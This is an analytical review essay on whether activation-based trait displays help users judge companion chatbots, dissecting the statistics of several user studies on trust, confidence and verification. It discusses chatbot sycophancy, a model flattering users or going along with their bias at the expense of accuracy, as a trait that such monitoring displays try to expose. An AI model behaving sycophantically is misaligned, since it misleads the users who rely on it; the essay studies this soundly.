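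An activation display also has limits that could be pointed out to users. For example, a score of "80% empathetic" does not mean that the chatbot is kind in four out of five replies. Showing a note about this when someone asks would apply the same method, though nobody has tested it on trait scores.

### Finding out whether the chatbot was right

In recent trials, chatbot users received feedback on the chatbot's answers, not on their own predictions of its character. The trials do show how much more knowing about a mistake affects people than seeing a display does.

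*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) tested factuality indicators, which are meant to help users judge whether an answer is true, in an experiment with 5,151 US adults. Each participant saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or a medicine dose. Most versions came with a sign of confidence, such as a label, a percentage or a cautious phrase, and some listed sources. Participants rated the chatbot, learned whether its answer was right, and then rated the chatbot again.

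Before they learned whether an answer was correct, people could hardly tell good answers from bad ones. They rated the accuracy of correct answers at 3.78 out of 5 and of incorrect ones at 3.63. A high-confidence indicator raised the rating by about as much as being correct did. After people learned the truth, trust among those who had seen a confidence indicator rose by 0.45 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong, and the type of indicator no longer had a significant effect. Trust fell most when an answer marked as high-confidence proved wrong. Warren and colleagues suggest that people judge such an error harshly because the indicator had led them to expect better.

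That extra penalty was small, and the ratings measured trust in the chatbot, not people's confidence in their own judgement. Someone who had believed the wrong dose could blame the chatbot without becoming less sure of their own ability to spot a bad answer. Participants also saw only one answer, in a screenshot, and had no decision to make. The result is still a warning for designers of activation displays, because a confident reading that proves wrong could reduce trust more than a hesitant one.

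Jones and colleagues found that feedback over several conversations can teach people which chatbot to believe, but that its effect is limited. Even with feedback, a chatbot that always argued for the wrong answer still persuaded people 61% of the time when they started out unsure of their own answer. Its influence fell to about the level of chance only when people started out very confident and also learned the right answers. People who are unsure have no firm view to weigh against a persuasive argument, and they can know that the chatbot was wrong before without knowing the right answer now.

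In another of their experiments, feedback did not have the same effect when the advice came from other people instead of an AI model. If users treat a companion chatbot as a person, they might learn less from its mistakes, but the researchers did not test this.

### Objections to relying on tests

Feedback can lower confidence without improving understanding. Chromik and colleagues did not test their participants again, so nobody knows whether seeing the results helped them predict the model. One participant felt sure that repeating the exercise would bring "a much better understanding", but the experiment gives reason to doubt such self-assessments.

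The lower rating people give after a test is not necessarily more accurate. The size of the drop depended on how many questions they got right, so it did not just reflect a general feeling of being humbled. But online participants tended to lower their ratings even after getting five out of eight, nearly three times the score expected from guessing. They may have read five out of eight as a mediocre exam mark, since the results page didn't say what a guesser would get. Without that comparison, a test can make overconfident people doubt their understanding more than they should.

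Tests also take effort. In the credit-limit study, sessions with the full chatbot took 16 minutes on average, compared with 10 for the explanation alone. The loan experiment took about half an hour. Few people will do that before talking to a companion chatbot. A chatbot's character can also drift during a conversation, so one test at the start may not stay valid for long. In a survey by Warren and colleagues of 1,000 regular users of AI, 14 said they always checked a chatbot's answers. But people do not necessarily dislike tests. Most of Chromik's participants, 85% of those supervised and 69% of those online, agreed that the procedure had helped them judge their understanding, although they were paid to complete it.

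The 246-person experiment is the most direct challenge to the claim that people need a test. Nobody told users with the display which of their ratings were wrong, yet their confidence did not rise, while the confidence of users without it did. Defenders of the third view can reply that users with the display could test themselves by comparing their predictions with the chart as they filled in the form. If that comparison kept their confidence from rising, the same chart might do much less on an ordinary chat service, where users don't fill in predictions.

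The 80-person experiment makes this reply harder to accept. Its participants also predicted the traits, and those in the display group then saw the scores, but they ended up about as confident as people who had no chart. But they had to remember their predictions and work out the differences themselves, while Chromik's participants saw their answers next to the right ones, with a count of how many matched.

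## Whether the measured gains show better understanding and better-judged confidence

The 246-person experiment is the best evidence for the first view and the main difficulty for the other two, so the dispute depends largely on what it measured. People with a display judged a chatbot's traits more accurately, meaning that their judgments were closer to the software's own trait scores. Only people without a display grew more confident, but that does not by itself show that the groups differed in how much their confidence changed.

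### Agreement with the instrument

Karny and colleagues compared people's ratings with trait scores calculated in the same way, and from the same trait vectors, as the readings on the chart. A smaller rating error therefore means that a user's ratings are closer to those scores. Whether the user also understands the chatbot better depends on whether this method measures the traits accurately.

Suppose careful readers would rate a chatbot's empathy at 0.5, but the software scores it at −0.4 because its zero point is in the wrong place. A user without a display rates it 0.6, which is 0.1 from the readers' rating and 1.0 from the score. With a display, the same user might compromise on 0, which is 0.4 from the score but 0.5 from the readers' rating. The researchers would count this as an improvement, although the user's judgement had become worse. If the readers had agreed with the software,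 the same compromise would have been a real improvement. The researchers cannot tell these cases apart, because they checked the scores against system prompts and not against independent ratings of the conversations.

Two participants who saw the changing chart illustrate the problem. One asked the assistant nine questions, ranging from national politics to their own retirement savings, and liked to watch the chart "swing" after each one. They had expected the chatbot to be empathetic (+0.4), saw empathy scores that averaged −0.46, and then rated its empathy at −0.4. Their overall error was among the lowest in the group. The other participant asked the role-play character for advice on making friends and getting work as an audiobook narrator. They ignored the chart, found the replies "very kind and empathetic", and gave the highest possible empathy rating, although the average score was −0.38.

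Karny and colleagues treat the person who watched the chart as a success and the person who ignored it as a failure. This is correct if the scores are accurate, but the first person may have learned only what the chart showed, and the second may have described the chatbot quite well.

One participant with the fixed chart provides some evidence in the instrument's favour. Their chart showed a very mildly empathetic assistant (+0.08). When they turned to personal finance, the software's empathy score dropped to −0.65 and stayed low for the next nine turns. The chart on the screen did not change, but the participant, judging by the text, agreed with the software. They found the chatbot "incredibly robotic and uncaring" and rated its empathy −0.7. This agreement is unsurprising because the researchers picked the participant for having ratings close to the scores. The researchers make no claim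 about how common such cases are.

Their account of these cases also gives display users an average error of 0.33, about half that of people working unaided, which is hard to reconcile with the other results. If that figure were right, the displays' effect would be several times larger than the reported *d* of −0.36. The participant who noticed the uncaring chatbot was chosen for a low error, yet that participant's error of 0.53 would be well above average. The effect sizes imply an average nearer 0.6.

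### Whether users could copy the answer

Karny and colleagues argue that display users could not simply read the rating after the chat off the display, because it required judging the whole conversation and no single reading could supply that judgement. They don't argue this for the predictions before the chat, which they describe as mainly a check that people could read the chart.

The wording of the task only partly supports this reply. The researchers asked participants to "rate the activation level" of each trait now that they had observed the conversation. They did not specify whether to judge the end of the conversation or all of it, as they acknowledge when they describe their measures. "Activation level" is also a strange thing to ask someone to rate when they have seen only text. People with a chart had been taught to read it and could point at a wedge to see a percentage of activation,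 so they could reasonably think they were being asked what the chart had shown. People without a chart had to take the words to mean something like "how empathetic was it?"

The reply works best for the fixed chart. That chart showed scores for the system prompt alone, before the conversation began, so it could not have revealed the conversation's average scores. Copying it could still help when a chatbot stayed near its initial scores, but could make ratings less accurate when the chatbot moved away from them. One participant "used the chart to guide ratings" and gave almost the same ratings after the chat as before it. They rated the assistant mildly sycophantic, although its score leaned strongly towards honesty on 10 of 13 turns. Their error was 0.83 against the average scores and 0.50 against the initial ones.

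The trouble is that the fixed chart may not have done much for these ratings. The reported *d* of −0.36 compares both display groups together with the group that had none, and a *d* of −0.32 separates the changing chart from the fixed one. If the pooled effect lies midway between the two charts, their separate effects are roughly

fixed chart: −0.36 + 0.16 = −0.20

changing chart: −0.36 − 0.16 = −0.52

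With just over 80 people in each group, chance alone typically shifts such a figure by about 0.16, so it could easily produce an effect of 0.20 but not one of 0.52. Most of the gain seems to come from the changing chart.

Copying is harder to rule out with the changing chart. A user could click through the six traits in the panel below the chart, see where the dots clustered and enter that position as the rating. The rating form appeared in the chat area when the time ran out, so the panel may still have been visible beside it. People with the changing chart also reported referring to their display more while rating the chatbot than people with the fixed chart did (*d* = 0.46, p = .004).

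Karny and colleagues are right that this takes more than repeating the last reading, because the user has to combine many readings. But a user could combine readings from a chart without forming any view of the replies. This would still be useful if the chart were accurate, just as a speedometer helps a driver know their speed. It would not show that the user had a better mental model of the chatbot that they could apply without the chart. The experiment did not test for this with a later session in which the chart was removed.

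### Picking the right side

The first version of the paper, from May 2026, reports a result on sign accuracy that the October version leaves out. Sign accuracy is the share of traits for which a user picks the right side, such as "honest" when the score is on the honest side of zero. At baseline, people picked the right side about 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Displays did not significantly change this (p = .67).

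It may seem impossible for people to get closer to the scores without getting better at choosing sides. But rating error also depends on how extreme the ratings are. Take a chatbot that scores +0.3 on three traits and −0.3 on the other three. A user who rates all six at +0.8 is off by 0.5 on three traits and by 1.1 on the others. The squared gaps are 0.25 and 1.21, their average is 0.73, and its square root is 0.85. Other ways of filling in the form give these results:

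| Ratings | Sides right | Rating error |
|---|---|---|
| +0.8 for every trait | 3 of 6 | 0.85 |
| +0.4 for every trait | 3 of 6 | 0.50 |
| 0 for every trait | No side chosen | 0.30 |
| +0.8 or −0.8, always on the right side | 6 of 6 | 0.50 |

A user who lowers every rating from +0.8 to +0.4 reduces their error by 0.35 but still gets half of the sides wrong. A user who never picks a side has the smallest error in the table. The user who gets every side right but exaggerates does no better than the one who rates everything +0.4.

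For a user who gives all six traits the same rating *c*, the error in this example is

error = √(*c*² + 0.3²)

so it shrinks as the rating approaches zero. A change from 0.58 to 0.51 would lower it from about 0.65 to 0.59. That is less than one point on the scale from −10 to +10, yet it would match the whole estimated effect of the displays on ratings after the chat.

Display users had a good reason to give milder ratings. An ordinary chatbot can score far below the extremes that fill a wedge, so a user who sees several short wedges learns not to mark 8 or 9. People who had only a list of definitions never learned how extreme a chatbot had to be to score 10. This knowledge is of some use, since a user who thought a chatbot was extremely empathetic may learn that it is only slightly so. But it is partly knowledge of how the software's scale works, and someone choosing a companion chatbot probably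 cares more about whether it leans towards flattery or honesty.

This could explain the smaller errors, but it has not been demonstrated. A p-value of .67 does not rule out an effect of the displays on sign accuracy, and people may have improved on traits with strong scores while guessing on the rest. Karny and colleagues link to public data that could test the explanation. If it is right, display users should have given ratings closer to zero than other people did, but their rankings of the six traits should match the scores no better.

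Sign accuracy also has weaknesses. When a trait scores +0.08, a rating of −0.1 counts as wrong though it is only 0.18 away, while a rating of +1 counts as right. If many scores were close to zero, the measure would mostly record noise. That might also explain why accuracy was lower than expected. The chart states which side each trait is on, so anyone who read it before the chat should have picked nearly every side correctly.

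The baseline figure of 52% is also puzzling because it suggests that people know almost nothing about a chatbot's character. In the 80-person experiment, people's predictions rose and fell with the scores on all 15 labels that the researchers could analyse. That experiment used a different model and different prompts, but it makes complete ignorance less likely. Misplaced zero points in the software would fit both results, because people could then tell which of two chatbots was kinder but still disagree with the software about whether either was kind.

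Anyone who reanalyses the data should also check that ratings and scores run in the same direction. The researchers describe a rating scale from −10 (sycophantic) to +10 (honest), but a positive trait score means sycophantic, so one of them must change sign before the subtraction. They presumably did this, since they describe a rating of +0.5 as mildly sycophantic. A sign mistake on one or two traits would push sign accuracy towards 50% and increase everyone's error.

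### A rise in one group and none in the other

The confidence result has a different weakness. People without a display rated their ability to predict the chatbot 0.41 points higher at the end of the study (p = .046), while people with one showed no significant increase. This doesn't establish that the display made a difference, because a change can be significant in one group and not in the other without the two changes differing significantly from each other (Gelman and Stern, 2006).

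In a blog post about the same mistake, Gelman gives the example of two experiments, one that finds an effect of 25 and another that finds an effect of 10. Each estimate has a standard error of 10, which is the typical amount by which chance throws it off. The effect of 25 is significant (p = .012) and the effect of 10 is not. The difference between them is 15, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²) = 14.1. Chance alone often produces a difference about as large as its standard error, so these experiments give little reason to think the effects differ.

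The problem also affects p-values far from .05. The blog post *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) compares a p-value of .005, which most researchers would call very strong evidence, with one of .2, which most would ignore. Results with these p-values from two identical experiments would be only about 1.1 standard errors apart. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, simulate two groups of 20 people with the same average change. Only one group's change is significant, because the other group's results are more spread out. They recommend comparing the changes directly in a single test.

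Neither version of the MIT paper reports such a test for confidence. The published figures allow a rough estimate of what it would find. A rise of 0.41 with p = .046 among 81 people implies a standard error of about 0.20. If the answers of the 165 display users were equally spread out, the standard error of their average change would be about 0.14. For the difference between the groups it would be

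√(0.20² + 0.14²) ≈ 0.24

If display users' confidence did not change, the difference would be 0.41, or about 1.7 standard errors, with a p-value of roughly .10. For the p-value to reach .05, their confidence would have had to fall by almost a tenth of a point. "No increase" could mean such a fall, but it could also mean a small rise that was not significant, and a rise would make the difference even smaller.

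The mistake is common. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* found that researchers who asked whether a treatment affects males and females differently tested for that difference only 29% of the time. An earlier analysis of 520 neuroscience articles found the mistake in about half of those whose design made it possible. Karny and colleagues avoided it in their accuracy results by comparing the groups directly. The statistical evidence is therefore stronger for the accuracy gain than for the confidence result, although the meaning of the accuracy gain is less clear.

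Karny and colleagues also compared changes in confidence directly in the 80-person experiment. Self-ratings on predicting unintended behaviour rose more among people with the chart than among people without it (p = .159). On harmful behaviour in particular, they rose slightly more among people without it (p = .543). Chance could explain both differences, and neither supports the idea that a display restrains confidence.

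### Trust in the two MIT experiments

The two experiments' results on trust also seem to conflict. Trust was higher with a display in the 80-person experiment but did not rise with one in the 246-person experiment.

| | 80-person experiment | 246-person experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the system prompt | The participant | The researchers |
| When participants first rated trust | After writing the prompt | Before meeting either chatbot |
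| Result | Higher final trust with a display (5.60 against 5.13, p = .042) | Trust rose without a display (+0.27, p = .014) but not with one |
| Direct test of the changes in trust | p = .437 | None reported |

If the two experiments really disagree, differences between them could explain why. In the 80-person experiment, the chart could reassure people that their own prompt had worked. One participant wrote that the chatbot had delivered its messages exactly as they had written the prompts, and added, "I'm so proud of it". Participants in the larger experiment had no chatbot of their own. They also first rated their trust before using a chatbot in the study, so that rating probably reflected their opinion of chatbots in general, and a pleasant conversation could easily raise it. A chart with a red sector for harmful traits may have counteracted that increase.

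But these explanations may be unnecessary. The published figures suggest that trust rose by about 0.17 points more with a display than without one in the 80-person experiment, and by about 0.27 points less in the 246-person experiment, assuming display users' trust stayed level in the latter. The difference between those estimates is 0.44 points, with a standard error of about 0.25. That is again around 1.7 standard errors, so Gelman and Stern's warning also applies to the comparison between the experiments. Displays could have the same small effect on trust in both settings, or no effect.

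The ratings from the 80 people give some support to the view that transparency mainly raises trust, and those from the 246 to the view that it restrains unwarranted trust. Neither result is strong enough to cast much doubt on the other.

### Confidence in each prediction

Even a clear difference between the groups would not show whether participants were less sure of the ratings they got wrong, because they rated only their general ability to predict a chatbot, not their confidence in each rating. The overall rating would not reveal, for example, that a user was certain and right about "honest" but wrong about "romantic" and suspected as much.

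Researchers who study metacognition, people's awareness of what they know, distinguish two qualities of confidence, calibration and sensitivity. Calibration is how well confidence matches accuracy. Sensitivity is whether people are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. As *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) points out, a person can be good at one and poor at the other. Both concepts come from psychology, though *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies them to AI models.

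Suppose Ana and Ben each make ten predictions about a chatbot and get six right. Ana says she is 60% sure of every prediction, so she is perfectly calibrated, but her confidence doesn't help identify the four wrong ones. Ben says he is 90% sure of the six he gets right and 60% sure of the four he gets wrong. His confidence averages 78%, so he is overconfident by 18 points. But his confidence is more useful than Ana's, because he would catch every mistake by checking the predictions he felt less sure about. A display that lowered his confidence to 60% on every prediction would eliminate his overconfidence, but also the differences in confidence that identify his mistakes.

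A common measure of sensitivity is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the probability that a person felt surer of a randomly chosen right answer than of a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Ana's AUC is 0.5, so her confidence does not help distinguish her right answers from her wrong ones. Ben's is 1, the maximum.

Sensitivity also depends on how hard the task is. If a display makes some predictions obvious, people will feel surer of those and get them right, so their AUC will rise even if they have become no better at judging their own predictions. Psychologists allow for this with the M-ratio, meta-d′/d′. Here d′ measures how well a person's answers separate two possibilities, such as a chatbot that will object to a plan and one that won't. Meta-d′ is the d′ we would infer from the person's confidence ratings if we assumed that the ratings reflected everything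 the person knew. A ratio of 1 means the ratings reflect all of that knowledge, and a lower ratio means they reflect only part of it.

*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) applied measures of this kind to 704 people in an experiment on AI assistants. Participants predicted their score on a final test and rated their confidence in each answer. They scored slightly higher than they predicted, by 0.93 of a question without AI, 0.53 with an ordinary assistant and 0.60 with an assistant that gave them feedback on their own thinking. These differences were not significant (p = .219). The average AUC was 0.75 without AI, 0.70 with the ordinary assistant and 0.75 with the feedback, also with no significant difference (p = .662). People in every condition had some idea of which answers were right, and the feedback did not measurably improve it.

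These participants underestimated themselves, so AI does not always make people overconfident. By contrast, in a study by Fernandes and colleagues described in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), people who used AI scored about 3 points higher but overestimated their scores by about 4. Both teams asked people to guess a score, so they could measure how far off people were, which the self-ratings in the MIT experiments do not allow. However, neither team asked people to predict how the chatbot would behave, which is different from knowing how well they had done with its help.

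The AUC also needs a fairly long test. It cannot be calculated for someone who gets everything right or everything wrong, because it compares right answers with wrong ones. This excluded 303 of the 704 participants in *Designing Against Deskilling*. The MIT study could easily have avoided the problem by asking "how sure are you?" beside each rating. Each participant rated six traits four times over the two sessions, so the question would have produced 24 pairs of confidence and error per person, 12 of them from the session in which some people had a chart.

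Users may trust the chart's predictions more than their own, and a single question about how confident they are in predicting the chatbot mixes the two kinds of confidence. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) measured them separately in a study of displays that marked a language model's uncertainty for the whole answer, for relations within it or for single tokens. Without a display, people's confidence in themselves averaged 4.28 and their confidence in the AI 3.24. With uncertainty marked for relations, the averages were 4.09 and 3.52. The researchers suggest that this display made the AI seem more reliable while reminding people that the task was hard.

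That would be a problem for the first view, because a tool could then reduce people's confidence in themselves while increasing their confidence in the AI. But the evidence is mixed. The figures above come from a statistical model, and in the raw averages confidence in the AI was slightly lower with the display (3.44 against 3.58). Only the lower self-confidence and the narrower gap between self-confidence and confidence in the AI appear in both sets of figures, and the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance.

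### Predicting what the chatbot does next

Better measures of confidence would not solve the problem of scoring people by their agreement with the instrument. People would have to predict something other than a trait score. Hong and Roth used counterfactual simulatability, in which people predict the model's answer to an altered question and are scored against its actual answer. This scoring does not depend on assuming that an explanation is faithful or that an internal reading is correct.

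Hong and Roth altered questions by replacing a word with a related one (such as "car" with "sports car" in "Could a cheetah outrun a car?"), changing "all" to "some", reversing an assumption or adding a fact. If these alterations rarely changed the model's answer, people could do well by repeating the original one. The researchers therefore measured how often AI judges repeated the original answer, and looked separately at cases where that answer was wrong.

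A similar test for a companion chatbot could start with a conversation where it supports someone's wish to change jobs. Users would predict whether it would object if the person had no savings, or if they said their mind was made up, and give their confidence in each prediction as a percentage. Researchers would then send the chatbot the changed messages. Some of the changes should make it behave differently, because otherwise a user who always predicted support would appear to understand it perfectly.

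Readers can usually tell from a reply whether a chatbot objected, but whether it was empathetic is a matter of judgement. Independent raters could make that judgement if they did not see the chart or the trait scores and did not know which users had a display. Several raters should read each reply, because people will not always agree about empathy, and users cannot be expected to agree with the raters more closely than the raters agree with one another. The researchers could then compare both the users' predictions and the trait scores with the raters' judgements. If the scores matched those judgements well, the smaller errors in the 246-person experiment would look much more like understanding. If the raters instead agreed with the participant who had found the chatbot "very kind and empathetic", the instrument would be at fault.

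## Whether people who think they understand will use a display

Even an accurate display helps only people who look at it and let it change their minds. Users who feel sure of their own judgement may do neither, so a display could help the most overconfident people least. This follows from the third view, according to which people notice the limits of their understanding only when something exposes those limits. The first view can be right only if such users are uncommon.

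In the 246-person experiment, Karny and colleagues compared everyone who had a chart with everyone who had none, so the *d* of −0.36 for ratings after the chat averages over people who used the chart and people who ignored it. If a third of the people with a chart had ignored it and gained nothing, the effect on the rest would have been about −0.54. If only one in ten users of a chat service consulted the same chart, the average effect would be about −0.05.

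### How four people used their charts

P224, one of four display users whose cases Karny and colleagues describe, wanted advice on friends and audiobook work. P224 looked at the changing chart but said it "didn't sway my behavior", because "I can read how the AI responded". The empathy score was negative on every turn, and the display highlighted its drop to −0.64 on the sixth, but P224 still gave the highest possible rating.

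P229, who asked about politics and savings, used the changing chart to investigate the assistant. They compared the chart's percentages during the conversation, noted which questions changed them most, and reversed their prediction that the assistant would be empathetic.

P146 thought their fixed chart indicated "decent empathy", but trusted the chatbot's replies over the chart when the replies seemed uncaring after the conversation switched to personal finance. The chart showed an empathy score of only +0.08, so P146 seems to have read too much into a very short wedge before deciding that the chart was wrong.

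P234, who had the same kind of chart, kept their first impression that the assistant was mildly sycophantic and concluded that the "AI matched prompt very well". P234 seems to have relied more on their own predictions than on the chart, although Karny and colleagues think they relied too heavily on the chart. P234's final ratings differed from their predictions by 0.12 and from the chart's scores by 0.50, both calculated in the same way as the rating error.

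Of the four users, only P229 clearly changed their mind because of the chart. This does not show how often users do so, because the researchers deliberately chose one person with a small error and one with a large error from each display group. They make no claim about how common each kind of behaviour was. The 165 display users answered written questions about the chart, so someone could count how many said they ignored it.

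### Whether P224 was wrong about the chatbot

Karny and colleagues treat P224's rating as a mistake, though they acknowledge that the replies read as supportive. They prefer the score because activations can reveal things that don't show in the text, such as a model going along with a user's bias at the expense of accuracy. The argument is strong for sycophancy, because a reader who doesn't know the facts can't tell honest agreement from flattery. It is weaker for empathy, because someone who wants a kind reply and gets one has little reason to care about a low score, unless the score predicts that the chatbot will turn cold later.

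There are also reasons to doubt the score. The software calculated it before the chatbot wrote each reply, and the human raters who checked the method read system prompts, not replies. The prompts used to create the empathy vector contrasted caring answers with answers that kept to the facts, so practical advice about audiobook work might score as unempathetic even when it is friendly. Two of the other conversations fit this explanation. P229's assistant averaged −0.46 while discussing politics and savings, and P146's averaged −0.51 after the switch to finance. If most practical conversations score below zero, a negative score does not distinguish an unkind chatbot from one giving friendly, practical advice.

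P224 may still have overrated the chatbot, since +1 is the top of the scale. The midpoint between that rating and the software's average score of −0.38 is +0.31, so P224 was closer than the software to the judgement of independent raters only if they placed the replies above +0.31 on average.

Those ratings would not establish whether the score reflected something that readers could not see in the text. To test that, researchers could collect conversations that raters consider equally kind but that have different empathy scores, and continue each one with the same difficult message, such as a user admitting to having cried all day. If the chatbot replied more coldly in the low-scoring conversations, the chart had given P224 information that they could not have got from the text. If the replies were equally kind, P224 missed nothing by ignoring the chart.

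### What display users reported

In the closing survey, people with the changing chart reported checking it more often (*d* = 0.68) and using it more when rating the chatbot (*d* = 0.46) than people with the fixed chart. If the answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen user of the changing chart would report more checking than a randomly chosen user of the fixed one about 68% of the time.

This is weak evidence that a changing display persuades people to use it when they see no need for one. Nobody has a reason to look at a fixed chart twice, so some difference in checking was almost inevitable. The figures also compare two groups but don't show how often either group looked. Self-reports are also unreliable. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of discrepancies* (2021) found that people's reports of their media use seldom match the logs. People who receive a tool from researchers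 may also feel they ought to say they used it.

The researchers also encouraged use of the display by teaching display users to read the chart and telling all participants to "pay attention to how its personality changes". Ordinary users of companion apps get no such instruction.

Records of what people did with the display would be better evidence. The interface made some records possible, since users had to point at a wedge to see its percentage and click a dot to return to an earlier turn, but Karny and colleagues report none. Such records would miss glances at the chart, and more clicks would not necessarily mean more checking. *PaperTrail* (2026), which tested a tool for tracing AI answers back to research papers, notes that extra clicks can also come from confusion or a clumsy interface.

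### Why people skip information

Beretta and Rinzivillo (2026), in *Not All Explanations Are Sought*, argue that people decide whether to read an explanation by estimating whether it will help them act, how it will make them feel and whether it will improve their understanding. They can misjudge all three. A user who has talked to an assistant for weeks may feel that they know how it thinks and dismiss an explanation as redundant. But a user who is fond of a companion chatbot may avoid its sycophancy score because the news could be unpleasant, and correcting overconfidence would not make that user look at it. Beretta and Rinzivillo offer a theory without new data, so they cannot say which reasons matter most.

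Experiments on other topics support the link between overconfidence and not looking for more information. Hong, Son and Kim (2026), in *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*, had 86 students diagnose fictional patients from a few symptoms. One group studied a sheet of diseases for five minutes beforehand, another could consult the sheet throughout, and a third had no sheet. After their first diagnosis, students who had studied the sheet briefly were overconfident by 28 percentage points, compared with 16 for those without it and 12 for those who could keep consulting it. The students who had studied it briefly asked for more symptoms in 42% of cases, compared with 60% in both other groups.

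A ten-minute chat might likewise teach people just enough to make them stop looking. However, the experiment varied what students had studied, not how confident they felt, so something other than confidence may have reduced their interest. *A Postdecisional Neural Marker of Confidence Predicts Information-Seeking in Decision-Making* comes closer to isolating the effect of confidence. People judging colours could ask to see them again, and did so more often when they felt less confident, even after the analysis allowed for their accuracy. Outside the laboratory, *Thinking without knowing* cites research on a home-buying website. Consumers who felt they knew more were less likely to use the site, and spent less time there when they did.

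Confidence can also affect what people do after they look at a display. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* reports an exploratory analysis in which each extra point of confidence in a first answer was associated with 42% lower odds of switching to an AI recommendation that contradicted it. P224, who saw the chart and kept their own view, fits this pattern. Keeping one's first answer is sensible when the confidence in it is justified.

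People also pay less attention to an AI system's explanation when the system agrees with them. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked people to predict whether university students would drop out, then showed them an AI system's suggestion. On one question, the system agreed with everyone's first choice, but the researchers had hidden an instruction to choose the wrong answer in the explanation. Of the people shown that explanation, 87% missed the instruction. Across the study, people spent about half as long on suggestions that agreed with them as on those that did not.

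Skipping did no obvious harm. People who made their final decision within two seconds were right 75% of the time, compared with 67% for those who took more than 20 seconds, perhaps because harder cases took longer. But those people could see at once whether the system disagreed with them. A trait chart doesn't show this to users who haven't made a prediction, so an overconfident user can glance at it and notice no conflict.

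In the 246-person experiment, participants rated their ability to predict a chatbot at the start, and those with the display later reported how much they had used the chart. Comparing these answers would directly test whether the people who felt surest at the start used the chart least, but Karny and colleagues do not report this comparison.

### What people do with sources and charts

No company appears to have published how often people open the panels that show a chatbot's reasoning. The rate may well be low, since participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) found such reasoning too long and repetitive to follow easily.

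The closest logged data from a real product concern source links. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. When Google displayed an AI-written summary, people clicked one of its cited sources in about 1% of visits. Chatbot users checked sources more often in a user study reported in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), but the highest rates, both for ChatGPT, were only about 22% for hovering over references and 12% for clicking them. Participants were still mostly satisfied.

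A chart beside the chat takes less effort to consult than a source on another page, so more people would probably look at it. Many might still ignore it once the novelty wore off, particularly if they trusted the chatbot. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people with more trust in a chatbot were less likely to check its answers elsewhere. Knowing more about chatbots did not make people check more, but it made them more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. Teaching people about chatbots may therefore help them judge the information they find without making them more likely to look for it.

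Even people who doubt a chatbot's work often fail to check it. In *Vibe Visualizing*, Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people with no training in data visualisation use ChatGPT to make charts about films or cars. The 178 charts averaged 1.89 design flaws each, such as missing units or shortened axes, and 22 were unusable. Participants still rated their confidence at 3.73 out of 5 and satisfaction at 3.93. Several trusted a chart because it looked clear. Eight participants expressed doubts about ChatGPT's work, but Lee and colleagues counted only three attempts to check the data in 60 sessions.

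Checking would have been hard for them. Two participants got charts of film budgets and earnings with opposite trends, because ChatGPT had averaged each year's figures for one chart and added them up for the other. Someone who sees only one of those charts has no obvious reason to ask about the calculation. A trait chart is similarly hard to check, because a user would have to know how the software sets the zero point to suspect that the label "unempathetic" might be wrong.

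### Relying on the display too much

People may also consult a display so often that they stop reading the replies critically. Karny and colleagues warn that users could depend on displays and lose their own sense of how a chatbot behaves.

A small study of hospital staff who plan nurses' shifts offers some evidence of this. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tracked the staff's eye movements as they considered an AI system's suggested changes to a shift plan. When the suggestions came with short explanations, people looked more at the explanations and less at the plan. They did not accept significantly more or fewer suggestions, or feel significantly more confident. Rollwagen and colleagues conclude that the explanations "substituted for" independent checking. That is possible, but people who read extra text have to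 look away from something, and the participants may have checked the plan just as well in less time. Three participants did not notice the explanations, so the same tool can distract some users and go unread by others.

A transparency tool may reassure people who do not read it. Warren and colleagues cite earlier research in which adding sources to a chatbot's answers made people more confident. Opening the sources helped them judge when to rely on the chatbot, though some still relied on it too much. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people who checked the citations trusted the answers less. People who checked random citations trusted the answer no more than one without citations. A user who sees a trait chart but never examines it could similarly take its presence as a sign that the chatbot is safe.

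The changing chart may carry a greater risk of dependence because it keeps drawing attention away from the text. If its zero point was wrong, P229 may have given up a better first impression because of it. P224 instead risked missing an accurate warning.

P146 compared the chart with the replies, which protects against both mistakes. Researchers could find out how many people do this by giving some users a false reading for one trait and explaining the deception afterwards. Users who depend on the chart would repeat the false reading in their ratings, while those who compare it with the replies should notice the mismatch.
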